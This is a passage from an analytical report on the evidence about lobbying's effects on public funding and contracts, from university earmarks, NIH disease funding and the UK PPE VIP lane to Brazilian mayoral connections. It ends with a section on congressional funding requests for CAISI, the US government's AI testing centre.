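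The second instrument, the previous year's lobbying, is harder to defend, because a university that pursues funding energetically one year will probably do so the next. Congressional staff told the economists that earmark requests start afresh every year, which slightly strengthens the case for it. The estimates roughly doubled without this instrument, so it affects the size of the effect but not whether there is one. The House result is also sensitive to a few universities. When de Figueiredo and Silverman removed California, Illinois and Massachusetts, the extra effect of lobbying for universities represented by a House appropriator fell by about 60 percent.

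Changes in the Senate committee's membership provide a simpler check. North Carolina lost its seat after the 1998 election. Its universities lobbied much more the next year, but their earmarks fell by half. Arizona gained a seat, and the average university's earmarks rose by 41 percent while lobbying stayed level. Illinois also gained a seat, and both lobbying and earmarks rose. Arkansas was the exception, as its earmarks rose after its senator retired. Four states are too few to prove much, but in three of them earmarks rose when the state gained a seat or fell when it lost one, and in North Carolina extra lobbying did not make up for the loss.

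### The average dollar and the next one

The return of $20 per dollar is an average, but a university deciding whether to spend more on lobbying needs the marginal return, which is what the next dollar would bring. De Figueiredo and Silverman put the marginal return at about $1.00 for universities with a Senate appropriator and $1.29 for those with a House appropriator, compared with average returns of $11.79 and $15.64 for the same universities. On these figures, the first few thousand dollars produce most of the return, and most of the later spending barely pays for itself.

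The equation largely determines the size of that gap. If earmarks rise with the logarithm of lobbying, the average return is always about $\ln L$ times the marginal return, and $\ln 125{,}726$ is 11.7. The economists also tried a straight-line version, in which the last dollar earns as much as the first. In that version, a House appropriator added $14.15 to the return on each dollar and a Senate appropriator added $11.88. A curve that flattens steeply fitted the data better, so returns probably do diminish, but the estimate of "about a dollar" is much less certain than it looks.

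The published version does not give dollar returns in its summary. De Figueiredo and Silverman (2006), under the same title, reported that 10 percent more lobbying brought 2.8 percent more earmarks with a House appropriator and 3.5 percent more with a Senate appropriator. They were slightly less dismissive of lobbying without an appropriator, writing that it may bring some benefit, although they could not distinguish that benefit from zero in many of their estimates.

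Applying the published percentages to the averages from the earlier data gives a rough estimate of the return in dollars. For a university spending $125,726 on lobbying and receiving $1.92 million, 10 percent more lobbying would cost about $12,600. It would bring in about $54,000 with a House appropriator or $67,000 with a Senate appropriator, which is $4 to $5 for each extra dollar. The estimate is rough because universities with appropriators differ from the average, but it suggests that some universities could still have gained from spending more. Many apparently expected to gain, since university lobbying rose from $23 million in 1998 to $62 million in 2003, according to Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005).

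In both versions, the result depends on who represents the university. Simple ratios leave this out. A newspaper analysis cited in *The Returns to Lobbying*, a later paper on local governments, found that 44 clients of one lobbying firm received $18.41 for every dollar they spent. One of the firm's clients was in the district of the then chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, who might have helped it without a lobbyist.

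### From a sentence in a report to a research grant

Earmarks for universities specify who gets the money. A soft earmark only urges an agency to support a subject, so it is less obvious that it should have any effect. In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, Hegde and Sampat (2015) studied soft earmarks at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They compared lobbying, soft earmarks and grants for 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008.

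Their method compares each disease with itself over time. This removes permanent differences between diseases, such as cystic fibrosis always having a better organised charity than an obscure metabolic disorder. It also removes changes that affected all diseases in the same year, such as a rise in the total NIH budget.

After years in which a disease's advocates spent more on lobbying, the congressional appropriations committees wrote more soft earmarks for that disease. The pattern held in both chambers, according to Hegde and Sampat's online appendix.

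The second link runs from Congress to NIH. Most NIH grants go to projects on subjects that scientists choose themselves. NIH also calls for proposals on particular subjects, and the grants it made through these calls averaged $2.1 million, about twice the average for unprompted projects. After a soft earmark, a disease received more money through the targeted calls. The estimated effect on funding for unprompted projects was less than a third as large, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Both estimates are imprecise, so the difference between them is only suggestive.

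Once Hegde and Sampat took soft earmarks into account, lobbying spending had almost no further relationship with NIH grants, as one would expect if disease groups influenced NIH through Congress and had little success lobbying the agency directly. Hegde told The Wall Street Journal that NIH pays attention to soft earmarks, even though they are not binding, because it depends on the same legislators for its budget (quoted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Deepak Hegde's research on the impact of lobbying on NIH funding*, 2014).

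The overall effect was modest. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* attributed 3 to 15 percent of NIH's new spending on rare diseases to lobbying and soft earmarks. The estimate covers only rare diseases, which received less than a third of NIH's grants, and it does not show whether the money was new to medical research or came from other subjects.

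### Useful information, but only from those who lobby

Hegde and Sampat argue that lobbying may still have improved funding decisions by telling legislators things they would not otherwise have known. No congressional office can keep up with 955 diseases. Advocates lobbied more as deaths from their disease rose, and there are signs that they also lobbied more after scientists had published more on it. Lobbying was also more likely to be associated with a change in NIH funding when the scientific opportunity was better. Such opportunities can appear quickly. For example, researchers published 6 papers on gastrointestinal stromal tumours in 2003 and 277 in 2005. A patient group that told a legislator about this increase would have helped NIH.

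The same pattern could also appear because advocates lobby when they expect to win. For example, they may lobby after a scientific advance, when NIH would be more interested in the disease anyway. Comparing each disease with itself over time cannot fully separate this explanation from an effect of lobbying.

That comparison also can't show what happens to diseases that never have a lobby, because it removes permanent differences between diseases. Hegde and Sampat list only 52 groups that lobbied for research on any of the 955 diseases. Even if all 52 told legislators the truth, legislators would have learned very little from them about most of the diseases.

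In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best studied 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. She combined data on NIH and Defense Department research spending with charities' tax records, congressional testimony and deaths from each disease, according to the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*. The number of large disease charities grew from about 400 in the early 1990s to over 1,000 by 2003.

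On average, each extra $1,000 of lobbying for a disease was associated with $25,000 more in research money for it the following year. The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013), which repeats the figure, warns that cause and effect can't be separated. A promising treatment might attract research money and also give patients a reason to organise. The 25-to-1 ratio is therefore not a reliable estimate of the return on a donation, especially since the universities' $15 estimate changed when de Figueiredo and Silverman separated universities represented by appropriators from the rest.

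Best found that money shifted towards diseases with strong advocates, and that the biggest losers were diseases that mainly affect women, such as cervical cancer, and diseases that mainly affect Black Americans, such as sickle cell anaemia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds*. Breast cancer was an exception because its advocates were very well organised. Lung and liver cancer gained less than their death rates would suggest, probably because many people blame the patients for smoking or drinking. Pancreatic cancer was at a disadvantage because its patients often die too soon to campaign. NIH's budget was growing quickly in these years, so a disease could receive a smaller share of the money and still get more than before.

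Advocacy also changed how officials judged how much funding a disease deserved. AIDS activists won so much research money in the 1980s that other groups began to compare spending with the number of people affected. In 1984 Rose Kushner, a breast cancer advocate, pointed out that NIH was spending about $11,000 per AIDS patient and $400 per breast cancer patient. Such comparisons became known as "dollars per death". Legislators liked the measure and pressed NIH to follow it, although NIH officials preferred to set priorities on scientific grounds. Over time, funding came to match death rates more closely.

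Changing the measure used to allocate funding is a subtler success for a lobby than winning a grant, and it can alter decisions for years, including those about diseases the lobby has never mentioned. The new measure, which counted deaths, was fairer in some ways because it helped lethal diseases with weak advocates. But counting deaths favours diseases that kill over those that disable people for decades, and it doesn't account for whether scientists have promising ideas to fund.

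More recent work suggests that the change was limited. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (2024) found that funding still bore little relation to disease burden. This doesn't contradict Best, whose data ended in 2007 and whose main measure was deaths, because the relationship could have strengthened and still be weak. Nor does it show that lobbying is responsible for the weak relationship. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, which compares 2008 with 2019, lists two other possible influences, the chance of a scientific breakthrough and simple increases on the previous year's allocation. Neither study repeats the lobbying estimates, so the older figures remain the best available, but they have not been tested directly on current budgets.

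On balance, the evidence from medicine suggests that lobbying shifted a small part of research funding, often towards diseases where research had a reasonable chance of succeeding. It distorted funding mainly because some groups had no one lobbying for them.

### Why well-funded campaigns fail

Studies of earmarks and disease charities concentrate on lobbying that is likely to work, because the requests are small and few people have a reason to fight them. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) took a broader sample in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They asked Washington lobbyists what they had most recently been working on, and followed the resulting 98 issues for about four years. Sixty percent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

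The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 percent of the issues where a comparison was possible, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47 percent, both close to chance. Having committee chairs or senior department officials as allies helped, but only modestly. That agrees with the university study, where an appropriator mattered more than a larger lobbying budget.

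Telephone companies ran and fully paid for a well-funded campaign against a 3 percent federal excise tax. They recruited consumer groups, including Mexican American organisations that said their community had some of the highest long-distance bills. Baumgartner and colleagues describe the coalition as a strong team, but it did not get the tax repealed during their study. In the same period, drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually opposed each other, asked the appropriations committees for more money to buy medicines for people without adequate insurance. They succeeded, though each company put in only $5,000 and each activist group $500. One obvious difference is that the telephone companies wanted Congress to give up revenue, while the AIDS coalition wanted more money for a programme Congress already funded every year.

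After many years, advocates of hearing tests for newborns won 22 grants to states, worth about $150,000 each, which they saw as a first step towards insurance coverage. Over the four years, Baumgartner and colleagues counted more than twice as many issues with significant policy change as with modest change like this. Campaigns on most of the 98 issues lasted at least six years, so a study that stopped after one budget would have counted some slow successes as failures.

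Money can affect policy even when its correlation with outcomes is near zero, because two effective lobbies can cancel each other out. When one side of an issue had a lot of resources, the other usually did too, since a serious threat brings opponents out. On the few issues where one side was much stronger, the balance of resources seemed to matter more. Policy changed on five of the twelve issues where those seeking change had the clear advantage, but on only one of the seven where opponents of change did. Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying, so a group that wins by keeping things as they are may be protecting something it gained years ago.

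Total spending on each side may also be the wrong thing to measure. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that a few established groups can shape policy even though overall spending cancels out. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* (Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues), members of the original team revisit the 98 issues to ask whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained an advantage, but their summary gives no answers yet.

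### What carries over to AI testing

The most transferable finding is that lobbying works best through someone who already has power over the money. For CAISI, that means a member of an appropriations committee, preferably the chair of the subcommittee that writes the bill covering NIST. Support from Obernolte on the Science Committee is no substitute, just as a North Carolina university could not replace its lost appropriator by hiring more lobbyists. A change in committee leadership could therefore have a larger effect than another letter with 26 signatures.

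The NIH evidence also gives some reason to take soft earmarks seriously, including the wording about CAISI in the report on a spending bill. Agencies may follow such wording because they need the committee's goodwill next year. But NIH had a budget of nearly $30 billion and regularly issued targeted calls, so it could please a legislator without disrupting most of its work. CAISI has at most $10 million for FY2026, and an instruction to test for one new danger might take staff away from testing for another. The NIH findings probably apply better to grant programmes such as UK AISI's Challenge Fund, where adding a heading takes little effort and researchers still have to compete.

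Universities' returns per dollar of lobbying do not carry over to AI safety. Anthropic declared $5.64 million in lobbying for the first nine months of 2026. Even at $11 per dollar, the lowest of the main university estimates, that would have produced $62 million, about six times the most that CAISI could receive for the whole year. The universities' lobbyists mostly sought earmarks, while Anthropic's worked on issues ranging from export controls to health care. An earmark also went to the university that paid for the lobbying, whereas a company that helps CAISI get a larger budget doesn't receive the money.

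AI testing also lacks the local ties that made earmarks attractive. A senator could open a new laboratory at a university back home, where the staff and students were voters. CAISI is a federal centre whose work is supposed to benefit the whole country, so no legislator can claim special credit for it. University laboratories that study AI safety do have local legislators, and they can receive earmarks again after a ban that lasted from 2011 to 2021.

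AI safety also has no patients to lobby for it. Disease charities could bring ill people to a hearing, and legislators could count how many of their constituents had died. The people whom a serious AI failure might harm do not know who they are, so they are even worse placed to lobby than pancreatic cancer patients. Advocacy groups and companies speak for them without being accountable to them.

AI safety also has no agreed measure of need. Deaths are a crude guide to research priorities, but they give advocates for breast cancer and AIDS research a common measure. A supporter of CAISI can point out that its British counterpart has almost six times the funding, and a sceptic can reply that companies already test their own models. Neither point shows how much public testing would be enough. Whichever comparison legislators adopt could shape budgets long after they forget who suggested it,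 as dollars per death did.

The argument that lobbying informs officials is also weaker for AI safety. NIH's scientists could check a charity's claim against published research, but only the developer of an unreleased AI model knows much of what matters about it, and CAISI would be testing that same developer. The developer may have good reasons to want more testing, or it may prefer tests that its own models are likely to pass, and an official may not be able to tell which.

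Hegde and Sampat compared ten years of changes across 955 diseases. CAISI has existed for about three years and has no close equivalent elsewhere in the US government. That leaves too few budgets for any statistical method to estimate the effect of lobbying, so an assessor has to rely on documents for AI testing.

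## What political connections have added to the chance of a contract

One advantage of studying contracts rather than budgets is that a government buying in a hurry may deal with thousands of firms within weeks, and its records can show which firms had a contact in office and which won work. Britain bought masks, gowns and other personal protective equipment (PPE) this way in spring 2020. Auditors, a High Court judge and a public inquiry have since examined how it chose the suppliers.

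### The high-priority lane

In March 2020 the UK government asked businesses to help supply PPE, and thousands filled in an online form. Other businesses went to ministers, legislators or senior officials, who forwarded the offers and then kept asking about their progress. To stop these enquiries disrupting the other buyers, officials gave referred offers their own mailbox and team of caseworkers. This high-priority lane, also known as the VIP lane, ran until May. There were no written rules on which offers could enter it, according to the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

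The auditors found that 9.5 percent of suppliers in the lane won contracts (47 of 493), compared with 0.7 percent of other suppliers (104 of 14,892). A referred supplier was therefore about 14 times as likely to win one.

Later counts give lower ratios. The chair of the pandemic inquiry, Hallett (2026), put the ratio at about 13 in *Module 5 Report*, but dividing her counts gives 12, so she probably rounded the percentages first. The number of winners has also changed as officials found firms missing from the list. In October 2025 the health minister, Smyth (2025), told Parliament that adding Luxe Lifestyle had brought the total to 52. The Cabinet Office, whose officials helped run the lane, gave two further versions of the total in its closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

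| Count | Referred | Others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office, suppliers | 9.5% | 0.7% | 13.7 |
| Hallett, suppliers | 12.6% | 1.1% | 11.9 |
| Cabinet Office, suppliers | 11.86% | 1.13% | 10.5 |
| Cabinet Office, offers | 6% | 1.4% | 4.3 |

The ratio falls sharply when the Cabinet Office counts offers instead of suppliers, probably because referred suppliers made more offers each and so had more chances to win. They may have been more serious businesses, or their caseworkers may have encouraged them to try again.

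### How much better offers could explain

None of these ratios measures how much a referral itself raised a supplier's chance of a contract. Officials who ran the lane told the inquiry that its offers were better. Large firms such as Amazon and Unilever had been referred by ministers and senior officials, while many people who used the online form gave too little information, did not respond to calls or offered goods the government did not want. If the officials were right, referred suppliers would have won more often even if all offers had gone through a single queue, and part of each ratio is a selection effect.

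A simple assumption shows how large that part could be. Suppose that only capable suppliers, meaning those that could deliver what the government needed, ever won contracts, and that in a single queue they would all have had the same chance. Then

$$\frac{47/493}{104/14{,}892} \approx 13.7 = \frac{q_r}{q_o} \times k,$$

where $q_r$ is the capable share of referred suppliers, $q_o$ is the capable share of the others, and $k$ is the number of times by which the lane multiplied a capable supplier's chance.

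If 5 percent of the other suppliers were capable, there were about 745 of them, and their 104 winners imply a 14 percent chance each. If 40 percent of referred suppliers were capable, that makes 197 firms, and the same 14 percent chance would have produced about 28 winners. The lane would then account for the other 19. The answer changes a great deal with the capable share of referred suppliers:

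| Capable referred suppliers | Winners expected in one queue | Winners added by the lane | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 33 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 28 | 19 | 1.7 |
| 68% | 47 | 0 | 1.0 |

This also depends on the share of other suppliers that were capable. If that share were 2 percent instead of 5 percent, better offers could explain the whole ratio even if only 27 percent of referred suppliers were capable.

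Nobody measured either share, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Contracts from the lane made up 31 percent of the health department's PPE contracts but 49 percent of its PPE spending, so they were about twice as large as the others on average, which fits the officials' account. But Hallett found that nearly two-thirds of referrers had not checked the suppliers they recommended. A caseworker wrote, a day after joining the lane's team, that only one of its suppliers had so far "proved any use", according to the UK Anti-Corruption Coalition's *Covid-19 Inquiry Reveals Scale of UK Pandemic PPE Procurement Failure* (2026). That is weak evidence, because the caseworker was new to the team and the coalition campaigns against such lanes.

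The two queues also affected each other. The lane had some of the most experienced staff, and an official update in April 2020 recorded that pressure over VIP offers was delaying more promising offers from larger manufacturers. If the lane slowed other offers, capable suppliers would have had more than a 14 percent chance of a contract in a single queue, and the table attributes too many wins to the lane.

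### The High Court ruling

Two campaign groups, Good Law Project and EveryDoctor, challenged PPE contracts with three suppliers, two of which, PestFix and Ayanda, had come through the VIP lane. The High Court ruled that the lane was unlawful because it breached the government's duty to treat suppliers equally (O'Farrell, 2022).

The clearest evidence was a set of sorting rules from April 2020. They gave an offer high priority if the company had more than 250 employees and could supply a large volume, such as a million masks, or if the offer was a donation or came from a "VIP". A small company with little to sell could therefore get high priority through a VIP referral.

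But O'Farrell also found that the officials who approved the PestFix and Ayanda contracts had not relied on the referrals. Both firms would have received priority anyway because they were offering large volumes of urgently needed equipment, including 50 million masks from Ayanda. English law requires a court to refuse a remedy when the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the unlawful conduct, so O'Farrell did not grant even a formal declaration against the government.

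The judge had to answer the counterfactual question directly, which is rare. Based on the ruling, both firms' contracts are graded "request matched" but not "change attributable". But the firms were only two of about fifty that won contracts through the lane, and their offers were unusually large. A supplier with a smaller offer had more to gain from the sorting rules, and no court has examined such a case in the same detail. PestFix is also an odd example of favouritism, because the auditors found that officials had put it in the lane by mistake.

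### What the Covid Inquiry found

In her July 2026 report, Hallett considered the lane as a whole and concluded that referred suppliers had three advantages: easier sorting rules, faster attention and more personal help. Caseworkers aimed to contact them within 24 hours. Prices were changing so fast that officials generally disregarded offers more than two weeks old, so a firm in the ordinary queue could lose its chance by waiting. Caseworkers also gave referred firms feedback that helped them complete or improve their offers.

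The Cabinet Office disputed some of this. In its statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, it said that the lane had backlogs too, and that the lane's leader was calling it "swamped" by the end of April. The head of the team that checked technical quality had also refused to rank offers by VIP status. This suggests that the advantage came mostly early, when officials decided which suppliers to call, and much less at the final decision.

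Meller Designs, a fashion company, is the inquiry's most detailed published example. Its owner, David Meller, was a friend of the cabinet minister Michael Gove and had given £3,250 to Gove's 2016 Conservative leadership campaign. On 19 March 2020 Meller emailed an offer of PPE to Gove's office, which forwarded it to officials, who did not reply. On 26 March he spoke to Gove and to Lord Agnew, the minister responsible for procurement. Officials later noted in emails that Meller had "Michael Gove's ear", and the company won seven contracts worth about £164 million.

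Gove told the inquiry that ministers did not decide who won contracts. The emails are good evidence that the friendship affected how officials handled the offer, but they do not show that the company would have lost without it. The evidence in this case also supports only the "request matched" category.

Fifteen of the 36 people who referred a winning supplier had links to the Conservative Party, then in government, and none had links to any other party. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how many of the people who referred losing suppliers were also Conservatives, but the records are too incomplete to show this. According to the National Audit Office's *VIP LANE PPE REFERRALS* (2024), auditors could find a recorded source for fewer than 250 of the referrals, and 144 of those had come from ministers' private offices. Because so many referrals came from Conservative ministers, many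 of the winners would have had Conservative referrers even if officials had ignored politics.

Rachel Reeves, then a senior opposition politician, referred about 20 suppliers, and officials rejected them all. That isn't strong evidence of bias either, because if each supplier had the lane's average 9.5 percent chance of success, all 20 would fail about one time in seven.

Contract results are another test of the officials' claim. If referred offers were better and officials held everyone to the same standard, the lane's contracts should have turned out at least as well as the others, but they mostly did not. Only 11 percent of the lane's contracts were directly with manufacturers, compared with 28 percent of the others, and officials knew that buying through intermediaries tended to raise prices. After the health department had finished its checks, 18 percent of the lane's contracts (21 of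 117) had a quality problem, compared with 7 percent of the others (19 of 257).

This suggests that officials set a lower bar for referred suppliers, but doesn't prove it. Contracts from the lane tended to be earlier, when the market was at its worst, and larger orders have more room for something to go wrong. The price evidence is weaker still. Hallett found higher average prices in the lane, but the data did not account for product specifications or delivery dates. Government auditors compared three buying routes across ten types of equipment and found the lane cheapest for three, most expensive for three and in the middle for four. The Anti-Corruption Coalition's claim that the lane cost 80 percent more per unit, which the Cabinet Office challenged, is therefore not reliable enough to repeat as a finding.

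Hallett found no corruption or cronyism in the final decisions on contracts, but called the system "inherently biased" towards people with government connections. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026) attributes the lane to a lack of readiness "rather than ill-intention". The Inquiry has not published its findings on one supplier, PPE Medpro, because of a criminal investigation.

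Priority offers also won contracts more often when the government bought Covid tests. Officials put offers referred by politicians or senior officials in a priority mailbox, and 16 percent of the offers in it led to contracts, compared with between 5.4 and 7.3 percent of offers elsewhere. The mailbox also held other promising offers, so its results are even harder to interpret.

### When American budgets rose and fell

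Studies of American contracts can follow many more firms, and some can use sudden changes in public spending. In *The Lion's Share*, Ağca and Igan (2023) studied an unexpected surge in defence spending. They found that firms that lobbied received contracts about a third larger than firms that did not, and that the pattern was similar for firms that made campaign contributions or had politically connected board members.

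Ağca and Igan asked whether connected firms were getting more because they were better. The increase was mainly among firms with limited ability to do the work efficiently, and on contracts that received less scrutiny. That is hard to explain by merit alone, since the firms best able to meet the Pentagon's needs should then have gained most. But Ağca and Igan say they cannot identify a causal link from their data, because a firm might lobby more when it already expects to win a large contract.

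Budget cuts are one way to test why firms lobby. In March 2013, automatic cuts known as the sequester reduced some federal accounts by a fixed formula and left others alone. *Doing More for Less?* (Ağca, Igan and colleagues, 2025) uses the cuts to compare contractors that depended on the affected accounts with those that did not. The cuts seem to have been a surprise, since share prices of firms that relied on government spending fell 2.3 percent relative to the market in the three days around them.

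In the following quarter, the 25 percent of firms least exposed to the cuts reduced their lobbying by about 12 percent, while the most exposed 25 percent increased theirs by 1 percent, even though less money was available. The most exposed firms also continued to lobby agencies and relied less on trade associations, as one would expect if they wanted contracts for themselves. Firms that lobbied more also won more contracts afterwards.

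Nearly all of the gap comes from the least exposed firms cutting back on lobbying, so the result is less dramatic than it first appears. Many firms had lobbied hard to prevent the sequester, and those it spared might simply have returned to their usual level. The study is also better evidence of what firms expected from lobbying than of what they received. Ağca and colleagues think firms were seeking preferential treatment, but they cannot rule out that some were giving officials useful information.

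### When a contact gains or loses power

A better comparison looks at the same firm before and after its contacts gain or lose power, much as university earmarks can be compared before and after a state gains or loses a Senate appropriator. Ağca and colleagues describe such a study by Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013), which used the 1994 election, when Republicans took control of both chambers of Congress. Companies whose board members had links to Republicans then received much more in federal contracts, while those with links to Democrats received much less.

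An election win for its directors' party does not improve a company's products, so merit is an unlikely explanation. But new majorities change spending priorities. If Republican directors were more common in industries that Republicans wanted to fund, those industries could have gained without anyone favouring particular firms.

Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2012) found that lobbyists' revenue fell significantly when a senator they were connected to left office. The lobbyists still had the same knowledge of policy and procedure, so clients must have been paying partly for access to the senator. The study measures what access was worth to clients, but they may pay for meetings that never win them a contract.

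Connections can also help a firm after it wins a contract. Brogaard and colleagues (2021) studied American contracts around the sudden deaths and resignations of local politicians. They found that connected firms bid low and later negotiated better amounts, deadlines and incentives. An assessor who looked only at the award would conclude that such a firm had won fairly on price.

How much a connection helps a firm also depends on who controls the agency awarding the contract. In *Agency Independence, Campaign Contributions, and Favoritism in US Federal Government Contracting*, Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs (2022) combined seven warning signs, such as a lack of competition, into an index of favouritism risk. They compared federal contracts from the same agency, state, product category and congressional term. When a firm's political donations rose from $10,000 to $5 million, its contracts scored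 about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on the index, a modest increase. In the agencies least insulated from politics, the increase was larger by about a third of a standard deviation.

Most of the effect came from donations to the president's party. Donors' contracts also showed more signs of favouritism when a political appointee helped approve them. These results are consistent with donors gaining through appointees, whom the president's party chooses. But the index records only suspicious circumstances. A contract with one bidder looks the same in the data whether officials kept rivals out or only one company could do the job.

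### Strong firms that hardly lobby

Migone, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Lobbying for Losers?*, used Canada's lobbying registers to study military purchases of fighter jets, naval surface ships, patrol vessels, and search and rescue aircraft. Firms with strong technology or a strong market position lobbied less than firms facing closer competition, and often did not lobby until after the award. Weaker firms lobbied to try to make up for their disadvantages.

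If weak firms lobby most, simply comparing firms that lobby with firms that don't will underestimate the effect of lobbying. Suppose strong firms win 50 percent of the time without lobbying, while weak firms win 20 percent of the time without it and 30 percent with it. If only the weak firms lobby, lobbying will appear to reduce the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, although it raises their chance by 10. The selection effect may have worked in the opposite direction in the high-priority lane, so an assessor has to find out who lobbied and why before adjusting a figure.

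The Canadian cases also help to explain why less suitable firms accounted for most of the gains that Ağca and Igan found in American defence contracting. Such firms have more to gain from a political connection. But four purchases are too few to show how common this pattern is, and a dominant supplier may have informal access that doesn't appear in the registers.

### Elections that could have gone either way

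*The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections* (Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto, 2026) has the strongest causal design in this group. It covers firms linked to one of the two leading candidates for mayor in Brazilian towns in the 2008 and 2012 elections. Some firms had donated to a candidate, some had sold goods or services such as leaflets or fuel to the campaign, and others had an owner who belonged to a party in the candidate's coalition.

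A firm that backs a popular candidate may differ in many ways from one that backs a hopeless candidate. But when one candidate wins with 50.2 percent and the other loses with 49.8 percent, the result could easily have gone the other way, and the firms behind the two should be similar on average. Comparing them comes close to a lottery in which some firms win a friendly mayor. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. If $x$ is the margin by which a firm's candidate won, negative for a loss, and $Y$ is 1 if the firm got a contract and 0 otherwise, the effect of the connection is the jump at zero:

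$$\tau = \lim_{x \downarrow 0} E[Y \mid x] - \lim_{x \uparrow 0} E[Y \mid x].$$

Firms that donated to a candidate who narrowly won were 37 percent more likely to receive a contract than firms that donated to one who narrowly lost. The increase was 38 percent for campaign suppliers and 20 percent for firms with an affiliated owner. These increases are relative, so if 10 in 100 donors to narrow losers got a contract, about 14 in 100 donors to narrow winners would. The value of the contracts, as a share of the town's budget, rose by 72 percent for donors, 39 percent for campaign suppliers and 40 percent for firms with an affiliated owner. The chance of a contract peaked two to three years after the election, so a study of only the mayor's first year would have missed much of the effect.

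The design shows that a connection to the mayor brought firms business, but the reason is less clear. A mayor may repay a favour, or may have learned during the campaign that a printer was cheap and reliable. Campaign suppliers and firms with an affiliated owner benefited more in sectors with more corruption, which suggests favours. But when the same firm donated in several towns, it did not win larger contracts where it had given more, as would be expected if donations simply bought contracts. The data also leave out losing bidders, so connected firms might have won more often because they bid more often.

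The percentages also don't apply directly to national governments. Brazilian mayors have considerable control over local contracts and appoint the officials who run the tenders, and the median town in the study spent only about $5 million a year on procurement. The results still give a rough sense of scale. If a place in the British lane had improved a supplier's chance by the same 38 percent as supplying a winning campaign in Brazil, 34 of the 47 winners would have won without it. The true effect in a national emergency may well have been larger, but it was probably nowhere near 14-fold.

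### When connections matter most

Urgency is clearest in the British case. By the end of July 2020, direct awards made up £10.5 billion of the government's £17.3 billion in new pandemic contracts. When buyers cannot compare every offer, whoever gets their attention first has a large advantage. During the American defence surge, officials also had more money to spend than they had expected. Urgency isn't essential, though, because the Brazilian towns were mostly making routine purchases.

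The evidence for the second condition points to a lack of direct competition more than to a shortage of bidders, which is how it is usually described. More than 15,000 suppliers offered PPE, but officials judged each offer against an internal benchmark instead of comparing it with rival offers. In Brazil, 30 to 40 percent of procurement spending went through tenders with a single bidder. Competition can also encourage lobbying. In the sequester study, firms responded more strongly to the cuts where competition was more intense, which shows that they tried harder to influence officials but not that they were more likely to succeed.

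Vague requirements let officials give weight to a supplier's contacts without admitting it. The lane had no written entry rules, and its staff assumed that a supplier was trustworthy if its referrer was. Narrow requirements can also favour a connected firm, as in the earlier example of asking for experience with unreleased models, so an assessor should check whether the stated need justifies each criterion.

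Of the four conditions, weak scrutiny has the broadest evidence behind it. Ağca and Igan found larger gains from connections where contracts received less scrutiny, and Fazekas and colleagues found stronger signs of favouritism in agencies with less protection from politicians. In Britain, two finance officials gave final approval to PPE offers worth less than £100 million, sometimes approving as many as 11 in a day. They were unlikely to notice when a supplier had reached them only through its connections. All four conditions can also arise when a government buys tests of new AI models, particularly if it needs the results before a release date and few firms have the skills to run the tests.

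## Repeated requests to Congress to fund government AI testing

Congress has set CAISI's budget three times, each time capping it at $10 million. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation has asked for more money every spring since 2024. CAISI is a useful case for studying the effect of repeated pressure because the requests, the White House's proposals and the results can be compared.

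### Three years at the same limit

A powerful champion seems to have mattered most in securing the institute's first $10 million, as Hall and Deardorff's account would predict. Congress finished the FY2024 spending law in March 2024 and let NIST use up to that amount to set up the institute. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced the money. The coalition sent its first letter about six weeks later, too late to explain the funding. A White House request doesn't explain it either, because President Biden sent Congress the FY2024 budget in March 2023, almost eight months before the administration announced the institute. Individual companies may have helped, since Anthropic had publicly urged Congress in April 2023 to invest more in NIST's AI work.

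For FY2025, NIST asked for $47.7 million more for AI research, standards and testing. On 23 April 2024, more than 80 organisations wrote to the leaders of both appropriations committees to support the request (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). Congress never passed a full FY2025 spending bill, so the committees' drafts never became law. A March 2025 law extended the previous year's arrangements, including the $10 million limit, to the end of September. Excluding earmarks, NIST's main research account stayed at its FY2024 level of $857.2 million.

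On 15 May 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and 23 other signatories again asked Congress for funding. The Trump administration had not yet published a detailed budget for NIST, so the coalition urged Congress to grant the $47.7 million that NIST had requested under Biden fourteen months earlier. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) then requested no increases and proposed cutting the research account by $150 million, not counting earmarks. Congress rejected most of the cuts, but its January 2026 package of three spending bills kept CAISI's funding limit at $10 million for a third year.

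| Fiscal year | White House request | Coalition letter | Leading AI companies that signed | Result for CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None for the institute | None | – | Up to $10m |
| 2025 | $47.7m more for NIST's AI work | April 2024, more than 80 signatories | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon | Up to $10m |
| 2026 | No increases at NIST | May 2025, 24 signatories | Anthropic | Up to $10m |
| 2027 | $16.1m more for CAISI | April 2026, 26 signatories | None | Undecided |

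### Companies that signed once

OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed only the first of the three letters, in 2024. So did other large companies, such as IBM, Cisco and Mastercard, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen. Anthropic signed only the 2025 letter, and Google, Meta and Nvidia signed none. Eleven organisations signed every year, counting sister organisations as one, including Carnegie Mellon University, FAR.AI and Trustible.

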